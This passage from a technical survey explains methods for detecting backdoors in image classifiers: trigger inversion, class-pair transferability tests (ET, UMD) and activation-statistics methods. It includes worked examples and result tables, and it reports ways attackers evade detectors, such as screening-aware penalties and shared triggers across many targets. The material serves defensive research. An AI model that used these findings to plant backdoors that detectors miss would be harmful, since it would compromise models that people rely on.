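PT-RED's search adds a pattern to the pixels, and it failed to detect an attack that replaces part of the image with a patch. Xiang and colleagues therefore tried adding the perturbation to the activations after the network's first convolutional layer. If f_1(x) denotes these activations, the search raises p(t | f_1(x) + v) instead of p(t | x + v), so the defender doesn't need to know how the attacker inserted the trigger. This version detected the patch attack. It also detected 88%, 100% and 100% of the models in the three groups of backdoored models from the main comparison, and raised no false alarms on the clean ones. In another test, the trigger multiplied some pixel values by 1.02 instead of adding to them, and the method found the correct pair with a p-value of about 2 × 10⁻¹³.

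Large visible triggers are a different problem, because there is no reason for them to be smaller than the perturbations for unattacked pairs. Xiang, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *Revealing Perceptible Backdoors in DNNs, Without the Training Set*, give the example of a tennis ball in photographs of chihuahuas that makes a model classify the dogs as Abyssinian cats. Their method fixes the size of the pattern and measures how well it works. For each pair (s, t) and each of several square widths w, it searches for the pattern v inside the square that gives class t the highest average probability. The statistic is the share of images that the best pattern sends to t:

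ρ_stw = (1/|D_s|) Σ_{x in D_s} 1{f(x with v in the square) = t}.

For an image 32 pixels wide, the squares might be 5 and 6 pixels wide. The method averages ρ_stw over the widths, identifies the pair with the highest average, and reports an attack if that average exceeds a chosen threshold.

This approach depends on two properties of visible triggers. Part of a trigger is often enough to activate the backdoor, so a small square can work. If the attacker placed the trigger in different positions during training, the model responds to it anywhere, so the defender can put the square almost anywhere in the image. The second property doesn't hold if the trigger always appeared in the same corner. Xiang and colleagues found that such a backdoor became much less effective when they moved the trigger by one row or column of pixels.

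A defender who has the training data can also use the pair search to find the poisoned images. *Reverse Engineering Imperceptible Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks* looks for a perturbation that meets two conditions. The model must label clean automobiles "truck" when the perturbation is added to them, and it must stop labelling the poisoned images "truck" when the perturbation is subtracted from them. The model should still label an ordinary truck "truck" after the subtraction, so the second condition separates poisoned images from clean ones with the same label.

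### The cost of searching every pair

PT-RED runs K − 1 times as many searches as Neural Cleanse, but each search uses images from one class instead of K − 1 classes. Suppose the defender has N clean images per class and each search takes T steps. Xiang and colleagues calculate that both methods then need

2NTK(K − 1)

back-propagations, the backward passes through the network that compute gradients. With ten classes and 100 images per class, this is 18,000 for every step. In their experiment, PT-RED was actually faster, taking an average of 698 seconds per model compared with 912 for Neural Cleanse. Moving one class to the target takes fewer steps than moving nine, especially when the backdoor works on only one of them.

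The amount of computation becomes a serious problem as the number of classes grows. CIFAR-10 has 90 pairs, CIFAR-100 has 9,900 and ImageNet has 999,000. Using fewer images would reduce the computation for each search, but with only a few images, a small perturbation may move them all into the target class even for an unattacked pair. In the 2019 tests on the four-pixel backdoor, accuracy was above 80% with ten images per class and became stable with more than 25. A search that pools images from all the other classes can use fewer per class, because nine classes with two images each still provide 18.

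L-RED combines this pooling with the ability to focus on a few source classes. It runs one search per target class and gives each possible source class s a weight w_s. If q_s is the share of images from class s that the current perturbation v sends to t, the search solves

minimise ‖v‖ subject to Σ_s w_s q_s ≥ π, Σ_s w_s = 1 and w_s ≥ 0.

Equal weights would give the usual average over source classes. L-RED starts with these and updates them after each step:

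w_s = e^{q_s/T} / Σ_c e^{q_c/T}, with T = −log(Σ_s w_s q_s).

T is a "temperature" that controls how evenly the method spreads the weights, and the sum in the formula for T uses the weights from the previous step. For example, suppose an early perturbation sends 60% of automobiles and 10% of each other class to "truck". The weighted average is 16%, so T is 1.86 and the automobile weight rises only from 11% to 14%. Later, the perturbation might send 95% of automobiles and 30% of each other class to "truck", with a weighted average of 85%. T is then 0.16 and the automobile weight is about 87%. The weights need to change gradually because the class that leads at the start may not be a source, and giving it all the weight immediately would keep the search on the wrong pair.

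L-RED's experiments also isolate the effect of averaging, which the comparison with Neural Cleanse could not. Xiang and colleagues ran the same kind of additive search in three versions, one with a score for each pair, one with a score for each target using equal weights, and one with L-RED's adjustable weights. They trained ten CIFAR-10 models for each attack. The table shows how many models each method classified correctly. A poisoned model counted as correct only if the method also identified the right target.

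| Trigger and number of sources | Each pair, 8 images per class | Equal weights, 8 images | L-RED, 8 images | L-RED, 2 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faint global pattern, 1 | 5 | 2 | 10 | 9 |
| Faint global pattern, 3 | 9 | 8 | 10 | 10 |
| Faint global pattern, 9 | 7 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Four-pixel square, 1 | 2 | 2 | 10 | 9 |
| Four-pixel square, 3 | 3 | 5 | 10 | 8 |
| Four-pixel square, 9 | 3 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
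| None (clean) | 7 | 10 | 10 | 9 |

With equal weights, the search found all 20 attacks with nine source classes but only four of the 20 with one. Averaging over source classes therefore hid most of the one-to-one backdoors, even when the search was for the right kind of trigger. The pair method did poorly because eight images per class were too few for it. L-RED gives only one score per target, but it avoided both problems. However, the tests covered few combinations of classes, because every attack with the global pattern targeted "truck" and every attack with the square targeted "automobile".

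L-RED was faster than the pair search only when it used fewer images. With eight images per class, both took roughly seven to eleven minutes per model, but with two, L-RED took less than three minutes. On CIFAR-100, L-RED needed only one image per class and found a backdoor with 15 source classes in under three hours, whereas the pair search would take several days.

The final weights also give some indication of the source class. In the ten models with a one-source square trigger, the true source, "airplane", had by far the largest average weight. "Bird" and "ship", which had the most collateral damage, had smaller average weights. Xiang and colleagues did not report how often the largest weight identified the source in individual models.

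### Choosing which pairs to search

Another way to save time is to stop searching unpromising pairs early. *Backdoor Scanning for Deep Neural Networks through K-Arm Optimization* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2021) treats each pair as one of many options of unknown value. The method, K-Arm, also has one option per target class for all-to-one attacks, and uses the same kind of mask and pattern as Neural Cleanse. It first gives every option two short rounds of search. It then usually continues with the option whose mask is small or has been shrinking fastest, but 30% of the time it picks one at random. The random choices matter because the true target's mask is often not the smallest at first. In samples of poisoned TrojAI models, it ranked first in only 60% to 70% of the models after the opening rounds and in about 90% by the end.

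With many classes, even two rounds per pair take too long, so K-Arm can screen the pairs using clean images. It keeps a pair (s, t) only if the model's score for t is among the top 25% of classes for at least 90% of the clean images of s. Shen and colleagues reason that training on automobile images that contain the trigger and are labelled "truck" also teaches the model to associate ordinary automobile features with "truck". The model may therefore give clean automobile images a higher truck score while still labelling them correctly, so a confusion matrix would not show the change.

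On the second to fourth rounds of TrojAI, an exhaustive search took more than 30,000 seconds per model. Screening cut K-Arm's time from 1,600–2,000 seconds to 110–170 and changed its accuracy at deciding whether a model was poisoned by at most two percentage points. Adding a search in the opposite direction, from t to s, increased the time to 200–340 seconds and raised accuracy from 75–80% to 89–91%. These figures do not measure how often K-Arm identified the right pair.

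The time savings were larger on ImageNet. An exhaustive pair search would have taken about two weeks per model, and Shen and colleagues did not complete it. K-Arm with screening needed about 2,000 seconds and correctly classified 11 of 13 models as poisoned or clean. When it searched in the opposite direction, it needed about 4,000 seconds and classified all 13 correctly. More generally, the *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) states that trigger inversion methods worked acceptably in more than half of the programme's rounds, but often needed substantial computing power and careful tuning.

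An attacker can also exploit the screening. Shen and colleagues trained backdoored CIFAR-10 models with an extra penalty that lowered the target class's score on clean source images. As they strengthened the penalty, K-Arm's detection rate fell from 100% to 70% and then 40%. The models' accuracy on clean images also fell, from 80% to 71% and then 66%, so ordinary testing might expose the attack.

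## Whether a perturbation carries over to other images and class pairs

Methods that score each class or class pair find an attack by comparing the scores. This requires enough unattacked classes or pairs, and some models have too few. Another approach is to compute a perturbation for one image or class pair and test whether it also works on others. A trigger works on many images, so this test can reveal a backdoor even when the model has few unattacked classes or pairs.

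### When too few classes are unaffected

A classifier with only two classes, automobile and truck, has only two possible targets. Suppose Neural Cleanse finds masks with sizes of 30 and 100. Their median is 65 and each lies 35 from it, so the MAD is 35 and both classes have an anomaly index of

35 / (1.4826 · 35) ≈ 0.67.

Any two different sizes give the same index, so neither class can reach the threshold of 2. PT-RED would set aside one of the two pairs and have only one value left to estimate the null distribution.

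Attacks with many targets cause a similar problem in larger models. *Enhancing All-to-X Backdoor Attacks with Optimized Target Class Mapping* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) tested six defences on CIFAR-10 models trained with a 5% poisoning rate. A single trigger, a white 3-by-3-pixel square, made the models assign images from the ten classes to between one and ten target classes. The table shows the average attack success rate, in percent, remaining after each defence.

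| Targets | No defence | Neural Cleanse | ABL | V&B | IBD | SCALE-UP | Fine-pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97.4 | 6.0 | 2.0 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 12.1 | 1.3 |
| 2 | 89.2 | 90.3 | 86.0 | 4.6 | 5.9 | 46.6 | 79.3 |
| 5 | 87.6 | 86.0 | 78.4 | 58.9 | 43.0 | 53.9 | 71.5 |
| 8 | 87.4 | 87.8 | 81.2 | 85.7 | 51.6 | 68.8 | 47.1 |
| 10 | 86.7 | 86.4 | 79.0 | 85.4 | 72.5 | 73.3 | 5.8 |

ABL and V&B look for training images that the model learns unusually quickly. IBD and SCALE-UP look for images whose predicted class stays the same when the defender amplifies the network's internal values or the image's pixels. Fine-pruning removes internal units that may support the backdoor. All six worked well against one target, but most became much weaker as the number of targets grew. Fine-pruning still worked well against ten targets, though its results varied widely between runs in several other settings.

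These figures measure repair, but Neural Cleanse's result came from failing to detect the attack. In the extended version of the study, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2025) show that with one target, the target's mask was clearly the smallest. With two or more, all the masks were of similar size, and the method classified the model as clean. In the 2019 tests, Neural Cleanse handled up to three targets among ten classes, but each target had its own trigger. When targets share a trigger, the search for "truck" includes images that the trigger sends to other targets, so the trigger no longer solves the search.

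IBD also worked better when each target had its own trigger. It reduced the success of these attacks to below 40% for every number of targets, but did so against a shared trigger only when there were two targets.

Defenders have paid less attention to attacks with many targets because they are harder for models to learn. At a poisoning rate of 0.2%, existing ten-target attacks succeeded 43.8% of the time, compared with 87.8% for single-target attacks. But Wang, Tian and colleagues raised the success rate of multi-target attacks by an average of 6.7 percentage points on CIFAR-10, 16.4 on CIFAR-100 and 14.1 on Tiny-ImageNet, while keeping accuracy on clean images within half a point of an unpoisoned model's. Low success rates are therefore no longer a good reason to ignore these attacks.

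A defender who has similar models to learn from can set a threshold without comparing classes. *Unsupervised Backdoor Detection and Mitigation for Spiking Neural Networks* (2025) suggests this for all-to-all attacks on networks whose units communicate in pulses, based on ten clean models and ten attacked ones. Most defenders don't have such a collection of models.

### Expected transferability

*Post-Training Detection of Backdoor Attacks for Two-Class and Multi-Attack Scenarios* proposes expected transferability (ET), a statistic with a fixed threshold. ET measures how often the smallest perturbation that changes the model's decision on one image also changes it on another image of the same class. TOP uses a similar idea but gives one score for the whole model instead of a separate score for each possible target, as ET does.

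For an image x, let v*(x) be the smallest perturbation that changes the decision f(x). A real search finds only an approximate solution, so Xiang, Miller and Kesidis define a set of acceptable ones:

V_ε(x) = {v : f(x + v) ≠ f(x) and ‖v‖ − ‖v*(x)‖ ≤ ε}.

The number ε is the amount by which a perturbation may exceed the smallest possible size. An image y of the same class belongs to the transferable set T_ε(x) if at least one perturbation in V_ε(x) also changes the decision on y. For two images X and Y drawn independently from class i,

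ET_i = P(Y ∈ T_ε(X)).

In the two-class example, a high ET for automobile images suggests that "truck" is a target. The defender calculates ET separately for truck images, so the test can flag either class or both.

To estimate ET, the defender finds a perturbation for each image, adds it to the other images of the class and records the set of images for which the classifier's decision changes. A different starting point may give a different perturbation, so the defender repeats the search until four searches in a row add no new images to that set.

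Suppose the defender has four automobile images, A to D. The table shows which other images each perturbation turns into trucks.

| Perturbation computed for | Works on, in a clean model | Works on, in a poisoned model |
|---|---|---|
| A | B | B, C, D |
| B | none | A, C, D |
| C | D | A, B |
| D | none | A, B, C |

In the clean model, the perturbations work on 1/3, 0, 1/3 and 0 of the other images. ET is the average of these shares, 0.17. In the poisoned model, the shares are 1, 1, 2/3 and 1, and ET is 0.92. The test flags "truck" as a target if ET is above 0.5, so it flags "truck" only in the poisoned model.

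### Why the threshold is one half

For two random images of a class, let P_MT be the probability that each one's perturbation works on the other, and P_NT the probability that neither does. The chance that X's perturbation works on Y is ET, and by symmetry so is the chance that Y's works on X. The two chances add up to the probability that at least one works plus the probability that both do:

2 · ET = (1 − P_NT) + P_MT, so ET = 1/2 + (P_MT − P_NT)/2.

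ET is therefore above one half exactly when mutual transfer is more common than no transfer. In the poisoned example, five of the six pairs of images transfer both ways and one transfers one way, so ET is 1/2 + 5/12 = 0.92, as before.

Mutual transfer should be rare in a clean model. If v*(x) also works on y, it must be at least as large as v*(y), the smallest perturbation that works on y. If v*(y) also works on x, the reverse holds too, so the two must be exactly the same size. This almost never happens for two random images, so if the searches were exact, P_MT would be zero and ET could not exceed one half.

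This argument does not involve a trigger, so it could apply to a poisoned model too. The poisoned case differs because of the margin ε. If a trigger works on every image of the class and its size is at most ε, it belongs to V_ε(x) for every x. The trigger then transfers from every image to every other, so ET is exactly 1. Real triggers may be larger than ε, and then a high ET is likely but not guaranteed.

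The margin can also allow some mutual transfer in a clean model. The threshold therefore depends on the assumption that, for at least half of all image pairs, neither perturbation works on the other image. P_NT is then at least 1/2, so P_MT is at most 1/2. To check this assumption, Xiang, Miller and Kesidis tested one clean classifier for each of six datasets, using 50 image pairs per classifier. For most pairs, the smallest perturbation they found that worked on both images was larger than those they found for each image alone. This supports the assumption but doesn't measure P_NT directly.

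They also proved that ET is at most one half in a simplified clean model. It reaches one half when images differ only in their distance from the boundary between the classes. The perturbation for the farther image then always works on the nearer one, but the perturbation for the nearer image never works on the farther one.

### Results with two classes and with several attacks

For the main test, Xiang, Miller and Kesidis made 145 two-class problems from six datasets and used 20 clean images per class. They ran one version of ET that searches for a faint added pattern and another that searches for a patch. The table shows how many classifiers each version judged correctly, which for a poisoned classifier meant finding every target class.

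| Dataset | Poisoned, added pattern | Poisoned, patch | Clean, pattern search | Clean, patch search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 45 of 45 | 45 of 45 | 45 of 45 | 39 of 45 |
| CIFAR-100 | 18 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| STL-10 | 16 of 20 | 19 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 17 of 20 | 19 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 20 of 20 | – | 20 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
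| MNIST | 20 of 20 | – | 20 of 20 | 19 of 20 |

Overall, the method was right for 239 of the 250 poisoned classifiers. Many of these classifiers, including all the CIFAR-10 ones, contained two backdoors with different triggers, each targeting a different class, so no class was unaffected. A defender who doesn't know the kind of trigger would run both searches. The patch search alone raised false alarms on 14 of the 145 clean classifiers, or about 10%.

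Mask and perturbation sizes also separated targets from other classes within each dataset, but no single threshold worked for all the datasets. For example, masks were generally larger for STL-10's 96-by-96-pixel images than for CIFAR-10's 32-by-32-pixel images, whether or not the class was a target. ET is a proportion, so it does not grow with image size.

In these attacks, poisoned images made up 9% to 29% of the target class's training images, so the results do not show how well ET works at very low poisoning rates.

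With more than two classes, the method treats every class except the suspected target as one large class. Xiang, Miller and Kesidis trained models on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and STL-10 with one, two or three attacks. The highest ET in each poisoned model was between 0.65 and 0.99, while in the three clean models it was 0, 0.27 and 0.004. The method needed only one to three clean images per class, but the experiment covered just nine poisoned models.

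Combining the classes again averages the affected ones with the unaffected ones. Suppose a trigger works perfectly on m of the nine source classes and no perturbation transfers among the rest. Then only (m/9)² of the ordered pairs of images would have both images in affected classes. This share is about 1% for one source class and 44% for six, so the trigger would have to affect at least seven classes to bring ET above one half. An attack that sends each class to a different target could go undetected by this version of the test.

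### From one class pair to another

Searching from a single source class avoids this dilution. For all-to-all attacks, *DeBackdoor* (2025) looks for a trigger that sends every image of one class to the same target. It achieved perfect detection scores on every dataset for all-to-all versions of WaNet and LIRA, an attack with a learned, nearly invisible trigger. In a general X-to-X attack, however, the defender doesn't know which classes are sources or how many pairs to look for.

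UMD, which Xiang, Xiong and Li designed for this case, also searches each class pair separately, but it then checks whether the results support one another. It estimates a trigger δ_a for every pair a and tries it on the other pairs. For another pair b = (s, t), the transferability from a to b is the share of clean images from class s that δ_a sends to class t:

T_ab = (1/|D_s|) Σ_{x in D_s} 1{f(δ_a(x)) = t}.

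With ten classes, the 90 estimated triggers give 90 × 89 = 8,010 values. The defender can calculate them without further searches by running the model on images with the estimated triggers.

Suppose one trigger makes a model classify automobiles as "truck", ships as "deer" and birds as "horse". Nobody has attacked the pair (cat, dog), but the model represents these classes similarly, so a small perturbation can make it classify cats as dogs. The transferability values might be as follows.

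| Trigger estimated for | Automobile to truck | Ship to deer | Bird to horse | Cat to dog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automobile to truck | – | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.10 |
| Ship to deer | 0.90 | – | 0.80 | 0.05 |
| Bird to horse | 0.80 | 0.85 | – | 0.15 |
| Cat to dog | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.05 | – |

A pattern close to the real trigger makes the model classify automobiles as trucks, and it also makes the model classify ships as deer. Because the same pattern works for all three attacked pairs, each pair is evidence that the others were attacked. The perturbation for (cat, dog) may be just as small, but it relies on the resemblance between cats and dogs, which does not help to make the model classify ships as deer.

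Xiang, Xiong and Li proved that if the attack succeeds perfectly and the search finds the best possible trigger, transferability from one attacked pair to another is at least as high as from an attacked pair to an unattacked one.

### Selecting the suspected pairs

UMD looks for a set S of pairs that transfer well to one another and poorly to pairs outside the set. Its score is

H(S) = min_{a in S} [Σ_{b in S, b≠a} (T_ab + T_ba) / (2(|S| − 1))] − max_{c not in S} [Σ_{a in S} T_ac / |S|].

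The minimum is the lowest average transferability of any pair in the set. The maximum is the highest average transferability from the set to any pair outside it. As in any X-to-X attack, no two pairs in the set may share a source class.

If S contains the three attacked pairs in the example, the least well-connected is (bird, horse), with an average transferability of (0.80 + 0.85 + 0.85 + 0.80)/4 = 0.825. Transferability to (cat, dog) averages 0.10, so H is 0.725. If S contains only the automobile and ship pairs, the average inside the set rises to 0.90, but (bird, horse) is now outside and both pairs transfer well to it, so H falls to 0.90 − 0.825 = 0.075. Adding (cat, dog) to the three attacked pairs would lower the minimum to 0.083. The score therefore favours the three attacked pairs, and their number does not have to be specified in advance.

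Because trying every possible set would take too long, UMD starts with the two pairs that have the highest transferability and repeatedly adds the pair that gives the highest score, until the set has as many pairs as there are classes. It then keeps the set size with the highest score. Xiang, Xiong and Li ran this selection five times from different starting sets to reduce the chance of settling on a poor set.

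### Testing the selected set

The selection always returns a set, even in a clean model, so UMD still has to decide whether the set indicates an attack. Like PT-RED, it uses the reciprocals of the estimated triggers' sizes. If m_S is the median reciprocal inside the set and m_0 and MAD_0 are the median and MAD outside it, the anomaly score is

r = (m_S − m_0) / (1.4826 · MAD_0).

Suppose the three attacked pairs have a median reciprocal of 4.0, while the other 87 pairs have a median of 0.8 and a MAD of 0.2. The score is 3.2/0.297, or about 10.8. In a clean model, (cat, dog) might have a reciprocal of 4.0, but if the other two pairs in its set have 0.8 and 0.9, the median of the three is 0.9. The score is then only 0.3, so a single small perturbation does not cause a false alarm.

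The threshold allows for the number N of pairs outside the set:

θ = Φ⁻¹((1 − β)^{1/N}),

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations for a normal distribution and β is the intended false alarm rate. With β = 0.05 and 87 remaining pairs, the threshold is about 3.2. On German traffic signs, which have 1,806 pairs, it is about 4.0.

Enough pairs remain for this test even when every class is a target. An all-to-all attack on ten classes involves ten of the 90 pairs, leaving 80 for comparison. With two classes, there are only two pairs and UMD may select both, so it can't replace ET in that case.

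### How well UMD found attacks and pairs

Xiang, Xiong and Li compared UMD with five other detectors on 280 poisoned models, whose trigger was either a faint X-shaped pattern or a small patch. The table shows the percentage of CIFAR-10 models that four of the methods judged correctly, with 20 models for each kind of attack. These percentages measure only whether the methods detected poisoning.

| Method | Clean | All-to-one | 2 pairs | 5 pairs | 8 pairs | All-to-all |
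|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 60 | 55 | 20 | 20 | 30 | 30 |
| PT-RED | 70 | 55 | 40 | 35 | 30 | 45 |
| K-Arm | – | 100 | 90 | 70 | 65 | 45 |
| UMD | 90 | 90 | 90 | 95 | 85 | 95 |

Across the kinds of attack, UMD detected an average of 91% of poisoned models on CIFAR-10, 91% on traffic signs and 85% on Imagenette, a set of larger photographs from ten ImageNet classes. K-Arm was the next best, with 74%, 87% and 77%, although it had the advantage of a threshold that the researchers chose using models they knew to be poisoned or clean.

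UMD flagged four of the 30 clean models (13%) as attacked, although the intended false-positive rate was 5%. Part of the excess may come from running UMD twice, once searching for added patterns and once for patches, and reporting an attack if either run found one.

In the models it detected, UMD recovered most of the attacked pairs. The table gives the average percentage recovered. "Fewest", "middle" and "most" stand for 2, 5 and 8 pairs on CIFAR-10; 20, 30 and 40 on traffic signs; and 3, 5 and 8 on Imagenette.

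| Dataset | All-to-one | Fewest pairs | Middle | Most pairs | All-to-all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 93 | 92 | 100 | 88 | 98 |
| Traffic signs | 90 | 72 | 83 | 79 | 86 |
| Imagenette | 96 | 87 | 75 | 70 | 65 |

Xiang, Xiong and Li attribute the lower figures, such as 65% for all-to-all attacks on Imagenette, to natural backdoors. The percentages are the share of attacked pairs that UMD found, and they don't account for the unattacked pairs it added. For an attack with two pairs, a set of ten that included both would score 100%. A defender therefore can't assume from these results that every pair in the set is part of the attack.

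The class pairs were still accurate enough to repair the models. Xiang, Xiong and Li used them, with the estimated triggers, to make CIFAR-10 models unlearn four kinds of attack. The average attack success rate fell to 11.2% or less, and accuracy on clean images fell by at most 1.8 percentage points.

A version of UMD that ignores transferability and scores each pair by trigger size alone detected all 40 poisoned CIFAR-10 models in the comparison, while the full method detected 38. But the simpler version also flagged all ten clean models, even with an intended false alarm rate of 0.1%. The full method flagged one, with an intended rate of 5%. Transferability therefore helped mainly by reducing false alarms. It also helped to identify the class pairs in all-to-all attacks, where the full method recovered 92% of them and the simpler version 72%.

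### What UMD depends on

UMD assumes that the attacked pairs share a trigger. If every pair had a different trigger, one estimated for one pair might not work on another pair's images. An extension selects several sets of class pairs in turn, one for each suspected trigger. In ten models with three all-to-one triggers each, it found 28 of the 30 triggers and wrongly reported two other sets. Each of those triggers still affected many pairs, so the test does not cover attacks with a separate trigger for every pair.

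UMD also detected eight of ten one-to-one attacks, helped by collateral damage. A mixed-label attack limits this damage and so would leave less for UMD to detect, but Yang and colleagues did not test UMD on their mixed-label attack.

An estimated trigger may work on only one image if the search uses a single clean image per class, but with too many images the search may pick up ordinary features of the target class, which transfer between unattacked pairs with the same target. The main experiments used 10 images per class for added patterns and 20 for patches. Xiang, Xiong and Li suggest starting with about 15 and halving the number if too many transferability values are high, which for ten classes means more than 180 of the 8,010 values.

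The method also needs trigger inversion to succeed for most of the attacked pairs. In an all-to-all attack, the model has to recognise an image's original class before it can assign the target for that class, so the attack's success rate rarely exceeds the model's accuracy on clean images. A search that requires 99% success may therefore miss the real trigger. UMD required 90%. Halving the number of poisoned images in an all-to-all attack from 3,000 to 1,500 reduced the share of pairs UMD recovered from 92% to 70%, though it still detected all ten models.

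Inversion is less reliable when the attacker uses little poison and limits the collateral damage. Yang and colleagues tested Neural Cleanse on one-to-one patch attacks with a dirty-label poisoning rate of 0.1%. It detected the attack and identified the right target in 94% of trials, but in only 48% when the attack used mixed labels. UMD uses a similar search for patches, so it may lose accuracy in the same way. It also has to run the search for every class pair, which took about 20 minutes per model on CIFAR-10 and more than four hours on Imagenette.

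## Activation statistics within each labelled class

Most of the methods described so far examine a trained model using few clean images or none. A defender who also has the training data can instead train a network on it and check whether the activations for each label form one group or two.

### Two groups under one label

In the running example, 6,000 training images are labelled "truck", of which 5,000 are ordinary trucks and 1,000 are automobiles with the trigger. The trained network classifies all of them as trucks, but it recognises the ordinary trucks by their intrinsic features, whereas in the automobiles it responds to the trigger and perhaps also to features of an automobile. The activations just before the output may therefore differ between the two groups.

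*Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (Chen, Carvalho and colleagues, 2018) explains why the activations of poisoned automobiles labelled as trucks should differ from those of real trucks by more than real trucks ordinarily vary. The training set also contains clean automobiles with the correct label, so the network has to learn features that separate automobiles from trucks, but nothing in its training requires it to separate one kind of truck from another. The argument is weaker for a clean-label attack, in which the poisoned and clean images are all trucks and differ only in the trigger.

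### Activation clustering

Chen and colleagues record the activations of the last hidden layer for every training image and compress each image's activations to ten numbers. They then split the images under each label into two clusters with k-means, which assigns each image to the nearer of two centres, moves each centre to the mean of its images, and repeats both steps until the clusters stop changing.

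The algorithm always returns two clusters, even for a clean class, so the defender must decide whether one of them is poisoned. The simplest test compares their sizes. A clean class tends to split fairly evenly, while the triggered images in a poisoned class usually form a smaller cluster.

Another test uses the silhouette score, which measures how well the two clusters are separated. If a is an image's average distance to the other images in its own cluster and b is its average distance to those in the other cluster, its score is

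s = (b − a) / max(a, b).

The class's score is the average over its images. A score near 1 means the clusters are far apart, and a score near 0 means the division is almost arbitrary. Chen and colleagues suggest a threshold between 0.10 and 0.15.

The most reliable test removes one cluster, trains a new network on the remaining data, and uses it to classify the removed images. Suppose the removed images are labelled "truck", and the new network classifies 10 of them as "truck" and 940 as "automobile". Dividing the number that keep their label by the number assigned to the most common other class gives 10/940, or about 0.01. A ratio below 1 marks the cluster as poisoned, and the most common other class, "automobile", is the likely source. The other two tests do not identify the source class, but a person can often recognize it from the images or their average.

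The table shows results for some of the handwritten digit and US traffic sign classes that Chen and colleagues tested. The last column gives the share of images removed from the poisoned class that the new network assigned to the source class.

| Class | Smaller cluster, poisoned | Smaller cluster, clean | Silhouette, poisoned | Silhouette, clean | Assigned to source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digit 0 | 15% | 47% | 0.21 | 0.08 | 90% |
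| Digit 2 | 15% | 43% | 0.10 | 0.08 | 98% |
| Digit 4 | 15% | 30% | 0.22 | 0.09 | 92% |
| Speed limit signs | 15% | 37% | 0.13 | 0.11 | 45% |
| Warning signs | 29% | 45% | 0.09 | 0.09 | 99% |

Poisoned images made up 30% of the warning signs and 15% of the other classes. The size test is unreliable at the higher rate, because the smaller cluster for warning signs was about as large as the smaller cluster for the clean digit 4. The silhouette score for warning signs was 0.09 whether or not the class was poisoned. Reclassification correctly identified whether each class was poisoned. Only 45% of the images removed from the speed limit class were classified as their source class, but almost none were classified as "speed limit". But reclassification requires training another network for each suspected cluster.

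When a class contained poisoned images, the clusters separated them almost completely from the clean ones. In the digit experiment with 10% poisoning, 99.97% of images fell into the right cluster, compared with 58.6% when Chen and colleagues clustered the pixels instead of the activations. The attack was all-to-all, like the one Gu and colleagues used, so every digit was a target. Activation clustering can still work here because it examines each class separately.

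Knowing the source class also made repair faster. Chen and colleagues relabelled the poisoned digits with their source classes and continued training the existing network on them. This took 14 passes, compared with 80 to train a new network on the full dataset, and reduced the error rates from about 33% to at most 1.6%.

### Spectral signatures

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, give each image a score instead of dividing the class into clusters. Let r_i be the activations for image i and r̄ their mean over all images with the same label. The method finds the direction v, of length 1, along which the centred activations vary most:

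v = argmax over ‖u‖ = 1 of Σ_i ((r_i − r̄) · u)².

This is the top singular direction of the matrix of centred activations. The image's score is its squared distance from the mean along that direction:

τ_i = ((r_i − r̄) · v)².

Suppose the network has only two activations and twelve images have the label "truck". Eight are typical trucks, two are unusual trucks, and two are automobiles with the trigger. Their mean activations are (2, 3).

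| Images | Activations | After centring | Squared distance from mean | Spectral score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight typical trucks | (1, 3) | (−1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| One unusual truck | (1, 8) | (−1, 5) | 26 | 1 |
| One unusual truck | (1, −2) | (−1, −5) | 26 | 1 |
| Two triggered automobiles | (7, 3) | (5, 0) | 25 | 25 |

The squared values add up to 60 along the first coordinate and 50 along the second, and the cross-products sum to zero. The top direction is therefore (1, 0), and the automobiles have by far the highest scores. Ranking the images by distance from the mean would have put the unusual trucks first.

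The method would fail in this example if the unusual trucks had activations of (1, 9) and (1, −3). The sum along the second coordinate would then be 72, so the top direction would change to (0, 1), and the automobiles would score 0 and the unusual trucks 36. The method works only if the poisoned images account for more of the variation than any natural difference within the class.

Tran and colleagues proved a condition under which this holds. Let ε be the poisoned share of the class, μ_D and μ_W the mean activations of clean and poisoned images, and σ² an upper limit on the variance within either group in any direction. The scores separate almost all the poisoned images from the clean ones if

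‖μ_D − μ_W‖² ≥ 6σ²/ε.

To meet the condition, the means have to be at least 6σ apart if one image in six is poisoned, and about 11σ apart if 5% are. The condition is sufficient but not necessary. In the example with twelve images, the scores separate the groups even though the means are only about 2.7σ apart.

Tran and colleagues added 250 or 500 poisoned images to one CIFAR-10 class, using eight combinations of trigger and class pair. After one round of removal, no poisoned images remained in nine of the 16 cases. The worst case was an airplane-to-bird attack with a single grey pixel, in which 57 of the 250 remained. Retraining still reduced the attack success rate in that case from 74.2% to 2.0%, compared with 1.2% for a clean network. The method also worked when they merged cats and dogs into a single "pets" class to increase its natural variation.

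The spectral signatures method does not identify the poisoned class. It removes the highest-scoring images from every class, and from each it removes 1.5 times an upper bound on the number of poisoned images. In the running example, even with an exact bound of 1,000, it would remove 1,500 images from each of the ten classes, or 15,000 of the 51,000 images. A defender could find the source of a dirty-label attack by looking through the removed images, but would have to know which class to look in.

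A large gap between a class's two largest singular values could mark it as suspicious, although Tran and colleagues did not test this rule. Adding triggered automobiles to the cat class raised its largest singular value from 1,017 to 1,884, but its second-largest only from 892 to 1,031. The largest value alone would be a poor guide, since it was 1,194 for the clean bird class.

### Testing each class for poisoning

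SCAn, a 2021 method by Di Tang and co-authors, fits a mixture of two Gaussian distributions to each class's activations and tests whether two groups describe the class better than one. If two groups fit clearly better, the class is a suspected target. The smaller group contains the suspected images. The test does not identify the source class, but a defender can inspect these images to find it.

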